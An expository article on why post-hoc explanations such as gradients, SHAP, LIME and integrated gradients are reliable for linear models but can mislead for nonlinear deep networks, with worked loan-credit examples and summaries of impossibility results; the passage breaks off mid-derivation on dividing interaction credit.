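# Why nonlinear feature interactions and scale make deep models hard to explain after training

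## What is a post-hoc explanation, and why is a linear model the easy case?

A post-hoc explanation is an account, made after training, of why a machine-learning model gives the outputs it does. Some post-hoc methods change the inputs and record how the outputs change, while others examine the model's internal computations. The alternative to post-hoc explanation is to use a model simple enough for people to understand directly. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018) distinguishes post-hoc explanation from this alternative and notes that people also explain themselves post hoc, since the process by which they make a decision may well differ from the process by which they explain it. Users like post-hoc methods because they can keep an accurate but opaque model and still get an explanation.

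A bank trains a model on past loans to predict who will default, and it refuses a loan to an applicant the model rates as high risk. The applicant wants to know which entries on the form counted against them, and what would have to change. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) notes that Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act already establishes a right to explanation in high-stakes cases, so the quality of the answer matters legally as well as technically. The answer is usually an attribution, which gives each input feature a score for its share in the output. An input feature is whatever unit the explanation refers to, such as a field on the application form, a word in a film review, or a patch of an image.

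### The linear model

Lenders have long favoured models for which this question has a clean answer. According to Lipton, the US credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. At the core of logistic regression is a linear model,

$$f(x) = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d,$$

in which each input feature $x_i$ has one fixed weight $w_i$ and $b$ is a constant. In the loan case $f(x)$ is the log odds of default, a scale on which zero means an even chance. Suppose there are three columns, $b = -2$, and the baseline (the reference input against which effects are measured) is the average applicant.

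| Input feature | Weight | This applicant | Average applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt as % of income | 0.05 | 40 | 20 | +1.0 |
| Late payments | 0.40 | 3 | 1 | +0.8 |
| Income, thousands | −0.02 | 50 | 70 | +0.4 |

The applicant scores 0.2 and the average applicant scores −2.0. The contributions, each equal to $w_i(x_i - \text{baseline}_i)$, sum to exactly the difference, 2.2.

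In this table, the slope is the same everywhere, so one more late payment adds 0.4 to anyone's score. If the function is nonlinear, the slope found for one applicant may be wrong for the next, so an explanation of one prediction can't be assumed to hold for others.

The contributions also add up exactly to the difference between the model's outputs for the applicant and the baseline, and they do not depend on the order in which someone swaps the applicant's values for the baseline's. Both properties hold in any additive model, meaning a sum of separate functions of one input feature each, even if those functions are nonlinear. *Computing SHAP Efficiently Using Model Structure Information* (2023) includes a short proof that an input feature in such a model contributes the same amount whichever others are already in place. This no longer holds when the model has interactions, which are parts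 of the output that depend on several input features jointly. An interaction belongs to no single feature, so someone has to choose a rule for dividing it up.

Finally, $d$ weights and a constant describe a linear model completely. Günther and colleagues proved that if a model is known to be linear, one prediction and the slopes at that point determine it uniquely. The guarantee fails if the function may wiggle around a straight line, however slightly. A general function of $d$ yes-or-no inputs has $2^d$ separate values, more than a million for twenty inputs, so it may have no description that is both short and complete.

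Even a single nonlinear step can make a feature's contribution depend on the order in which the features are changed. Logistic regression converts log odds into a probability through an S-shaped curve, which puts the average applicant at 12% and this one at 55%. Changing the late payments first, from the average applicant's one to this applicant's three, raises the probability from 12% to 23%. Changing them last raises it from 35% to 55%. The late payments therefore contribute either 11 or 20 points, even though the weights and the applicant are the same.

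### Four tools, and what they return for a linear model

The simplest attribution method is the gradient, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, which measures how fast the output changes for a tiny change in one input feature. For a linear model, it is the coefficient $w_i$. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call the gradient the natural analogue of the coefficients for a deep network, but show that it fails on a function that flattens out. Their function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays level. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though $x$ alone raised the output.

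Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

It returns each input feature's share of the difference $f(x) - f(x')$, and the shares sum to that difference by the fundamental theorem of calculus. A linear model's slope is constant along the path, so the integral is $w_i$ and feature $i$'s share is $w_i(x_i - x_i')$, which is the last column of the loan table.

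The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's average output when the input features in a set $S$ keep their actual values and the rest vary as they do in the data. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

which returns the change in output when input feature $i$ joins, averaged over all orders in which the input features could join. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made this the basis of SHAP, now a standard software tool; extensions of the idea score groups of input features for their joint effects. The linear case takes two lines. If the input features are independent, $v(S)$ equals $b$ plus $w_jx_j$ for everything in $S$ and $w_jE[x_j]$ for everything outside it, where $E[x_j]$ is the average value of $x_j$.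 Adding $i$ to any set therefore changes the output by $w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$. An average of identical numbers is that number, so the Shapley value is again the contribution in the table, and dividing by $x_i - E[x_i]$ gives back the weight.

LIME works by imitation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed to alter the input many times, run the model on each altered copy, and fit a simple function $g$, usually linear, to the results:

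$$\arg\min_{g}\; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g).$$

Here $L$ is the mismatch between $g$ and the model, $\pi_x$ gives more weight to copies close to the original, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated candidates. LIME returns the coefficients of this surrogate, a simpler function that approximates the model near one input.

When LIME imitates a linear model, it recovers the coefficients only up to a factor, and on tables that factor differs between columns, so comparing two columns by the size of their scores can mislead. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives the factor for tables. LIME first turns each column into a yes-or-no feature that records whether the altered value falls in the same quarter of the data as the original. A column's score is then its true weight multiplied by the gap between the column's average inside that quarter and its average outside. For the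 model $10x_1 - 10x_2$, with eight further columns that the model ignores, LIME gave scores of about 11.4 and −4.1 for the two that matter and zero for the rest. Narrowing the neighbourhood setting from 1 to 0.53 made the second score vanish. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), by the same two researchers, confirms that scores are proportional to the true weights in the default software. For a linear model of word weights, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives a score of about 1.36 times the weight times the word's value in the document, so the factor of 1.36 is the same for every word.

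### From weighted sums to networks

A neural network consists largely of linear models with nonlinear functions between them. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Neurons that take the same inputs form a layer, and their outputs feed the next layer. Without the nonlinear functions, a hundred layers would reduce to $d$ weights and a constant, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. The nonlinear function lets even a single neuron produce an interaction. For example, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1, then $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise.

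Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each. Every layer has an attention step and an MLP. The attention step moves information between tokens in proportions that depend on the text. The MLP is a small network that processes each token's numbers separately. Both add their results to the token's list. In a transformer, "neuron" means one unit in the middle of an MLP, and large models have many of them.

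### Linear models that resist explanation

Some critics, of whom Lipton is the best known, dispute that linear models are the easy case. If transparency means that a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, a linear model with thousands of columns is not transparent, while a compact neural network may be. If it means that every part has an intuitive meaning, the columns must be meaningful too, and linear models often need heavily engineered columns to match the accuracy that deep networks reach on nearly raw data. I think the objection about size is weaker, because anyone can sort a thousand exact contributions and read the largest, whereas there is no similar remedy for a column that nobody can interpret.

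Lipton gives another example, a model of flu risk in which the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the data also include columns for old age, infancy and immunodeficiency. A column's weight depends on which other columns are in the model, and this dependence is strong when the columns are correlated.

The Shapley value shows the difficulty because it requires choosing how to fill in the input features outside $S$. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two methods. The interventional method ignores the known values when filling in the rest, while the observational method uses what one would expect given the known values. For the paper's model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at the input (1, 1, 1), where every feature has mean 0 and variance 1, both methods give 1, 2 and 3 if the features are independent. If $x_2$ and $x_3$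 have correlation $\rho$, the interventional values don't change, but the observational values for these two features become $2 + \rho/2$ and $3 - \rho/2$, which both approach 2.5 as $\rho$ approaches 1.

The choice between interventional and observational Shapley values has practical consequences. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default on data from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's input features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their averages. This lowered the predicted risk far more with the interventional ranking than with the observational one. On health survey data, a linear model didn't use body mass index as an input, but the observational version still gave it credit because it correlates with inputs the model did use. However, the observational version was better at identifying the 40 genes, among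 1,000, that determined a simulated drug response. The right version depends on the question. The interventional answer is the relevant one for an applicant who wants to know what the bank's model did, and for a linear model it is still $w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$.

A linear model can also give weight to a column that has no relation to the target, because that column is correlated with another one. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a simple example. One column records a signal plus a disturbance, $x_1 = s + d$, and another records only the disturbance, $x_2 = d$. The perfect predictor of $s$ is $x_1 - x_2$, with weights 1 and −1, so the two columns look equally important although the second contains no information about $s$. Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues,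 2024) gives a medical example in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model gives weight to age to subtract its effect on blood pressure.

Gradients, LIME, integrated gradients and the common forms of the Shapley value all assign importance to suppressors. The usual test of faithfulness, the agreement between an explanation and what the model computes, does not catch this. It removes an input feature that the explanation marks as important and checks whether accuracy falls, and removing a suppressor does lower accuracy. Haufe and colleagues conclude that no model, however simple, can be interpreted unambiguously without knowledge of how its training data arose. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) says that such examples refute the idea that linear models are easy to interpret.

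That goes too far if the question is what the model computes. The function $x_1 - x_2$ does depend on $x_2$, and changing $x_2$ alone changes the output by exactly the weight times the change. Suppressors instead make it unsafe to draw conclusions about the world from a weight. An auditor who finds a weight on a protected attribute such as sex may take it as proof of discrimination when the model is using that column to remove the attribute's influence from another column. An explanation computed from the function alone can't prevent that mistake, even when the model is linear.

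Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (May 2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of input features by importance can be faithful, stable and complete if some features are correlated in a way that lets training produce conflicting attributions. A ranking is faithful if it puts $j$ above $k$ whenever the model's attribution for $j$ is larger, stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce, and complete if it decides every pair. The proof assumes that, for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that gives the first a larger attribution and another that gives the second a larger attribution. A complete ranking must put one of the two first, and a stable ranking must keep that order for every model, so the ranking is unfaithful for one of the models. The researchers checked the proof by computer in the language Lean.

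Their example is again a loan. Income and the debt-to-income ratio correlate strongly in lending data. Over 20 retrainings of the same model, SHAP can rank income as the main driver about half the time and the debt-to-income ratio the other half, which would change the reason the lender gives a rejected applicant. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that were unstable in this way. Linear models can have this problem too. The Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that pushes weights to zero, tends to keep one column from a correlated group and drop the others, and which one it keeps can be close to arbitrary.

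The four-line proof depends on the assumption that training can produce models that rank the columns differently. That assumption fails for a procedure that always returns the same model, as ordinary least squares normally does on fixed data. The theorem rules out reading a single model's ranking as a fact about the data, but the contributions still explain that particular model exactly. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging attributions over 25 or more retrained models and reporting ties where columns are interchangeable.

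### A nonlinear network small enough to check

Some nonlinear models are easier to explain than they look, just as linear models can be harder. The standard example is a one-layer transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). It adds two whole numbers modulo 113, as if on a clock with 113 hours. It was trained on 30% of the possible pairs and eventually learned to answer the rest.

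Nanda and colleagues worked out the method from the weights. The network represents each number as an angle, using sines and cosines at a few frequencies. Its attention step and its neurons then combine these into the sine and cosine of the sum, using the trigonometric identities for adding angles. The network scores each candidate answer $c$ with terms of the form $\cos(\omega(a + b - c))$, where $\omega$ is one of the frequencies, and all the terms peak together at the correct $c$. When the researchers removed the frequencies this account depends on, performance collapsed, and removing the others did no harm.

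Attribution to the inputs would have revealed none of this. If the second number may be anything, knowing the first tells you nothing about the answer, so Shapley values for this algorithm would split the credit equally between $a$ and $b$ on every question. The answer depends entirely on the interaction between the two inputs, which makes the algorithm about as far from a linear model as a function of two inputs can be. It was tractable because there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, so a computer can run the network on all of them to test any proposed explanation. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible inputs that are two tokens long.

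## What can an explanation of one prediction tell you about a nonlinear model?

Nanda and colleagues ran their clock-arithmetic network on every possible input. Nobody can do that with a thirty-column credit model, and a user usually sees only one prediction and one explanation. That is enough to work out the rest of the function if the model is linear, but if it is nonlinear, how much the user can infer depends on how much the function can bend between the inputs someone has checked.

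### Where a slope misleads

A gradient can be zero for an input feature that matters, as in Sundararajan and colleagues' example $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$. At $x = 2$ the zero is correct, since no change smaller than 1 affects the output, but lowering $x$ by more than 1 would reduce it. Researchers call this saturation. It is common in classifiers because their outputs level off as the predicted probability approaches 0 or 1. In the loan example, an applicant with log odds of 6 has a 99.75% probability of default, and one fewer late payment would lower that by about 0.1 percentage points, compared with about 10 points for an applicant at 50%.

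The function $f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(100x)$ has the opposite problem. It stays within 0.1 of the straight line $x$, but its slope, $1 + 10\cos(100x)$, swings between −9 and 11 over a distance of about 0.03. The slope is negative at 47% of points, although raising $x$ by 1 always raises the output by at least 0.8. At $x = 0$ the slope is 11, which predicts a rise of 0.11 for a step of 0.01, close to the true 0.094. For a step of 0.1 it predicts a rise of 1.1, but the true rise is 0.046.

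One remedy is to average the slopes over a neighbourhood, as SmoothGrad does with randomly altered copies of the input. On the wavy function, a neighbourhood a few tenths wide gives an average close to 1. On the flat one, the average stays at 0 unless the neighbourhood extends below $x = 1$. The right width depends on the shape of the function, which is what the user is trying to find out.

The size of the error follows from a standard formula. If the slope never changes faster than a rate $\beta$, then

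$$|f(x+h) - f(x) - f'(x)\,h| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\beta h^2,$$

so a slope is reliable for steps that are small compared with $1/\beta$. For the wavy function $\beta$ is 1,000. Small steps are not always available. In a language model the natural change is to mask a whole token, and *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) proves that a gradient-only estimate of the effect then has an error that grows with the square of the change. As long as the curvature along the way stays above some minimum, only second-order information can remove the error. Where the curvature is small or cancels out, the gradient may do well enough.

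### How finely networks divide their inputs

A network of ReLU neurons is piecewise linear. Each neuron in the first layer switches on or off at a flat boundary, so together these neurons divide the input space into pieces. Neurons in the second layer divide those pieces further, along boundaries that are straight within each piece and bend where they cross an earlier boundary. Within a final piece no neuron switches, so the whole network is a linear model there. For example, $\min(x, 1)$ equals $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, a single neuron with two pieces that meet at 1. The gradient at a point therefore describes exactly how the network's output changes with each input throughout the piece containing that point, and its usefulness as an explanation depends on how far that piece extends.

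*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) showed that, in the worst case, the number of pieces grows exponentially with depth, because each layer can map several parts of its input onto one another, and whatever later layers do then repeats in every part. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (2026) proves that transformers can also have exponentially many pieces. One well-known construction produces a sawtooth with $2^n$ teeth using only $3n + 4$ neurons, so 64 neurons give about a million teeth. But when Hanin and Rolnick added slight random noise to its weights in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), most of the teeth vanished.

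They then counted the pieces in ordinary networks. A randomly initialised network has about as many pieces along a straight line through the input space as it has neurons. Training on MNIST images of handwritten digits changed the count only slightly. In a second paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), they tried to increase the number by making a network with 96 neurons memorise random labels for random points in a plane. Their theory predicts $96^2/2 = 4{,}608$ pieces before training, and memorisation raised the number by no more than a small factor.

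The pieces are few only compared with the theoretical maximum. The bound on their average number grows with the number of neurons raised to the power of the input dimension. For a network with 192 neurons and the 784 inputs of an MNIST image, the bound is $2^{192}$, or about $6 \times 10^{57}$, so nobody could list the pieces and explain each one. The pieces are also small. Hanin and Rolnick measured the distance from an input to the nearest boundary as between $0.4/N$ and $1.5/N$, where $N$ is the number of neurons. For 192 neurons, that is less than 0.01.

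However, the gradient can remain a good guide across hundreds of small pieces if neighbouring pieces have nearly the same slope. It is a poor guide to $\min(x, 1)$, which has only two pieces, because the slope drops from 1 to 0 at $x = 1$.

It also matters where the boundaries lie, and long training moves them. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, estimated the density of boundaries around data points during training. In a four-layer network trained on 1,000 MNIST images, the density fell, rose, and then fell again from about the 10,000th step, as the boundaries moved away from the training images and gathered where the predicted class changes. They found similar behaviour in larger image networks and in a small transformer trained on Shakespeare. Hanin and Rolnick may have missed the late fall on MNIST because they stopped after 20 passes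 through the data, or roughly 9,400 steps. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, prove that a low density of boundaries near the data limits how much the function can vary there, and they link low density to networks that compress their inputs into few dimensions.

After long training, an explanation based on the slope at a typical input holds over a wider neighbourhood. But the network bends most near the line between two decisions, and people who ask for an explanation are often close to that line, like a loan applicant who was narrowly rejected.

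### Opposite behaviour, same attribution

A gradient describes the model only near the input. Integrated gradients and SHAP were meant to avoid this limitation by comparing the input with a baseline that may be far away. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that this comparison creates another problem. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if the attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

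The proof constructs pairs of models. Here is a pair with one input feature, a baseline of 0, and straight lines between the listed points:

| $x$ | 0 (baseline) | 1.5 | 2 (the input) | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of model A | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Output of model B | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

Near the input, A's output rises and B's falls. With one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the output minus the baseline output, which is $2 - 1 = 1$ for both models. Changing A's output at the baseline from 1 to 5 changes its attribution to −3 without changing the model near the input. The same construction can combine any behaviour near the input with any attribution, because the model's output can always be changed elsewhere. Linearity extends this to models with many input features, since a model may depend on only one of them. The theorem requires a baseline at least partly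 outside the neighbourhood in question and a class of models flexible enough to contain such bent lines, which includes ReLU networks but not linear models.

Suppose a user wants to know whether raising $x$ would raise the output, and decides using a rule, possibly a random one, that depends only on the attribution. Models A and B have the same attribution, so the user answers "yes" with the same probability $t$ for both. That answer is correct for A but not for B, so the user is right with probability $t$ on A and $1 - t$ on B. The user would do exactly as well by ignoring the attribution and answering "yes" at random with probability $t$.

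Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied cancer trials and took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. In a flexible model, a value of zero doesn't support that conclusion.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and training may never produce a pair like A and B. But Bilodeau and colleagues also show that the failure is common even among very simple models. For functions of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, the attribution at $x = 1$ has the opposite sign to the slope at least a quarter of the time, for a range of baselines.

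They also ran an experiment, training ten networks on each of five tables (including data on credit approvals and on the age of abalone) and each of three sets of images. For 20 test inputs per network, they varied one input feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output. They then tested whether the attribution could predict which direction raised the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

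The results for tabular data are stronger evidence than those for images, because the image tests treated single pixels as input features and a user would rarely ask about one pixel. That the simple methods succeeded also fits the theory, because both questions were local. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always distinguish a sensitive feature from an insensitive one if the neighbourhood is small enough, even where SHAP and integrated gradients can't.

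Trained models can also behave alike but get different attributions, as in the second half of the theorem. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared trees, linear models and neural networks that made equivalent predictions. Attributions agreed perfectly between models of the same class trained on the same data, but the rate of disagreement across classes was 61.9%. Neural networks were a partial exception, since their attributions also varied considerably within the class. A bank that chooses a tree over a linear model for slightly better accuracy therefore also changes the reasons it gives customers for its decisions.

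Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct method, which is to run the model on altered inputs and look. If the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of input, and the question is whether it moves by $\varepsilon$ anywhere within a distance $\delta$, then $n$ random trials detect a sensitive feature with probability at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and never raise a false alarm. With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five trials on one feature give 92%. For ten features that may matter jointly, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the researchers put the cost at about 20,000 trials, and it grows exponentially with the number of features.

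LIME and SHAP also query the model on altered inputs, but they use the answers less efficiently. In *The Query Channel*, Karakaya and Ercetin (2026) treat each query as a message sent over a noisy channel and calculate the minimum number of queries any method needs to identify the features that matter. They found that at some query budgets the answers contain enough information, but regressions like those in LIME and KernelSHAP, the standard approximation of Shapley values, still fail. The model's curvature acts as extra noise and can make fine-grained explanations unattainable.

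### What an explanation rules out

Bilodeau and colleagues test whether an attribution answers a fixed question. Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation narrows down the model at all. They start with a class of functions that the model might belong to, such as all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1. Learning the prediction at $x_0$ rules out every function with a different output there, and learning the explanation then rules out those that would have a different explanation. The explanation is informative if it leaves a simpler set of functions than the prediction alone.

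To measure simplicity they use Rademacher complexity, a standard quantity in learning theory that records how well a set of functions can fit pure noise. Draw $n$ inputs from the data, toss a coin to give each a label $\sigma_i$ of +1 or −1, and find the function in the set $\mathcal{F}$ that matches the labels best. Averaged over many draws, the result is

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \frac{1}{n}\,E\Bigl[\max_{f \text{ in } \mathcal{F}} \bigl(\sigma_1 f(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n f(x_n)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

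If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set of functions that can match any labels has complexity 1, and a set with a single function has complexity 0, because the coin tosses average out. The definition excludes empty explanations such as "The score is 0.2 because the model's output is 0.2", which is perfectly faithful but does not narrow the set.

In the table below, an anchor is a rule, such as "debt above 35% of income and more than two late payments", together with its precision. Precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same decision as the input being explained. A counterfactual is an input that gets a different decision.

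| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions; all polynomials | Functions with limits on the slope and on how fast it changes |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Some counterfactual | Continuous functions; trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth; functions with a limit on the slope, if the output is also given |
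| Anchor with precision of 100% | – | Trees of any depth |
| Nearest counterfactual | – | Continuous functions; trees of any depth |

The proof for gradients uses the same freedom as the wavy function. Suppose a differentiable function fits the coin-toss labels best. None of the sampled inputs will be exactly at $x_0$, so we can bend the function in a tiny neighbourhood of $x_0$ until its gradient there matches the explanation, without changing its values at the sampled inputs. The explanation therefore rules out infinitely many functions, but the remaining set is no simpler because it fits noise as well as before.

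SHAP averages the model over large parts of the input space, but its explanation at $x_0$ depends only on the model's overall average and on its outputs at inputs that share at least one exact value with $x_0$. If the columns are continuous, a random sample contains no such inputs, so a deep tree can fit the sample and still output anything at them. The same argument applies to additive models built from deep trees, even though SHAP recovers each column's contribution exactly for an additive model. The contributions are right for this applicant but place no limit on how the model treats an applicant with slightly different numbers. Günther and colleagues point out that any number of uninformative explanations is still uninformative.

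When features are correlated, a SHAP explanation can depend on the model's outputs for inputs that never occur in the data. If two columns are always equal, for example, the usual interventional version of SHAP still evaluates the model on combinations where they differ. In one of Günther and colleagues' examples, altering the outputs on those combinations changes how SHAP divides the credit between the two columns, even though every prediction on real data stays the same.

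The exceptions in the last two rows of the table describe a whole region. An anchor with 100% precision guarantees the same decision throughout a box, and the nearest counterfactual guarantees that no closer input gets a different decision. Counterfactual software usually doesn't provide the second guarantee, because it runs a local search and returns a nearby input with a different decision without proving that it is the nearest.

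A limit on a model's slope is not enough to make gradient explanations informative. The function $x + 0.0001\sin(10{,}000x)$ has a slope between 0 and 2 everywhere, yet you cannot infer the overall trend from the slope at any one point. If there is also a limit $\beta$ on how fast the slope changes, the error formula above applies to every input near $x_0$. Alternatively, the developer can accompany the explanation with a guarantee that it changes by at most $\delta$ per unit of distance within a distance $r$ of this input. Gradient explanations are then informative even if all we know about the model is a limit on its slope.

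### Do trained networks meet these conditions?

Strictly speaking, ReLU networks have no finite $\beta$, the bound on how fast a function's gradient can change, because their slopes jump at every boundary between linear pieces. Networks with smooth nonlinear functions do have a finite $\beta$ on any limited range of inputs, but the theory doesn't specify how small it must be for a gradient to be informative. At $\beta = 0$ the function is linear and a gradient reveals everything, and as $\beta$ grows without limit the gradient reveals nothing. Günther and colleagues leave open how much information remains in between.

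Researchers know more about Lipschitz bounds, which limit the slope. In the first result for transformers, *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that standard attention has no such bound if inputs can be arbitrarily large. A bound does exist on any limited set of inputs, but *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that it grows with the size of the inputs and the length of the text. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that having to limit the inputs matters little in practice, because a language model has a finite number of possible inputs.

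A guaranteed bound can be too large to be useful. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) limited the size of the weights in transformers with 145 million parameters so that they could calculate such a bound. With a bound below 10, the model reached 21% accuracy on internet text. To match the 39.4% accuracy of an ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to $10^{264}$.

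That number combines the worst case of every component, as though each one amplified exactly the direction that the next amplifies most, so it is an upper limit on the model's steepness rather than an estimate of it. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the model with the enormous bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. The true slope may be modest, but nobody has proved that, and the theorems require a guarantee. Low bounds are easier to achieve in small networks. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, Newhouse and colleagues trained a network with a bound of 15.2 that was as accurate as one with a bound of 7,619.

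Training can also reduce curvature. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) proves that low curvature limits how much the gradient can differ between nearby inputs, which also makes it harder to find a near-identical input with a very different explanation. Günther and colleagues cite this line of work as evidence that accurate image classifiers can have low curvature. But these models were built to be smooth, and someone given an explanation of an ordinary model generally has no guarantee about its slope or curvature.

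### Is the user asking for less?

Günther and colleagues argue that an explanation of one prediction depends on how the model behaves at other inputs, because every practical method computes the explanation by probing the model there. They also doubt that anyone can judge a method by looking at each explanation in isolation. Their argument responds to the objection that it may seem unfair to fault an explanation for revealing little about other cases, since most people who ask for one don't want to reconstruct the model. An applicant, for example, wants to know about one refusal.

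The reply works better for some explanations than for others. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) compares explanations to statistics such as an average or a p-value, which compress something large into a few numbers and are useful only if people know which question the numbers answer. Counterfactuals and anchors meet this condition. A counterfactual, for example, shows what would need to change to get a different prediction. Attributions are supposed to show which input features are important, but different methods give very different results for the same prediction, so they can't all be measuring the same thing.

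Counterfactuals show that Günther and colleagues' standard can be stricter than a user needs it to be. Suppose a lender tells an applicant, "With debt at 30% of your income, we would have approved the loan." The applicant can act on this statement, and its truth doesn't depend on how the model treats other inputs. It is still uninformative by the Rademacher measure, because it fixes the model's decision at only one more point.

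Narrowing the question helps attributions much less. Bilodeau and colleagues already tested them on narrow questions, each about one input, one feature and one direction. SHAP and integrated gradients failed these tests, while running the model on a few altered inputs would have given the answer directly. Attributions do provide what their formula computes, such as how the output differs from the baseline and how a given rule divides that difference among the input features. Few applicants would think to ask for this, and when features act jointly, the division also depends on the choice of rule.

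The counterfactual establishes only that the applicant would be approved with debt at 30% of income. An applicant who reduces it to 28% would also expect approval, but the bank could still refuse, because a nonlinear model's output can rise and fall as debt decreases. To promise approval for every figure below 30%, with everything else unchanged, the bank needs either a limit on how fast the model's output can change or a proof that covers the whole range. With such a limit, a modest number of test runs at different debt levels can be enough. When several inputs may change at once, the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and for large networks a proof can be computationally infeasible.

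## How should credit be divided when inputs act together?

Suppose a lender refuses applicants only when they have both high debt and a record of late payments. A refused applicant would have got the loan if either problem had been absent. The two features produce the refusal jointly, but an attribution must give each one its own score.

### Measuring a joint effect

To divide a joint effect, you first have to separate it from the effects that the features have alone. As in the Shapley formula, let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the input features in $S$ are present, with the rest at their baseline values. For two features, the interaction is whatever the separate effects leave unexplained:

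$$m(\{1,2\}) = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\emptyset).$$

Larger sets follow the same pattern of inclusion and exclusion:

$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T).$$

Mathematicians call this the Möbius transform, and game theorists call its terms Harsanyi dividends. The terms for $S$ and all its subsets add up to $v(S)$. Two small functions illustrate the terms with a baseline of 0.

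| Inputs present | AND: output | AND: term | XOR: output | XOR: term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

The lender's rule is an AND, so its output comes entirely from the interaction between its inputs. XOR outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. Each input adds 1 on its own, and when both are 1, an interaction of −2 cancels those effects.

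The Shapley value splits each term evenly among the features in it. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) traces this observation to the economist John Harsanyi. Each input of the AND therefore gets ½. For XOR at (1, 1), each input gets $1 - 2/2 = 0$, although changing either one would flip the answer. The zeros correctly divide the difference between the output and the baseline output, which is zero, but most readers would take them to mean that neither input matters. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that a feature relevant to the prediction can have an exact Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant feature has a non-zero one.

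A function with terms of several orders shows what the even split loses. Take

$$f = x_1 + 4x_1x_2 - 2x_1x_2x_3$$

at the input (1, 1, 1), again with a baseline of 0. The Möbius terms are the coefficients 1, 4 and −2, and the output is 3. Splitting each term evenly gives

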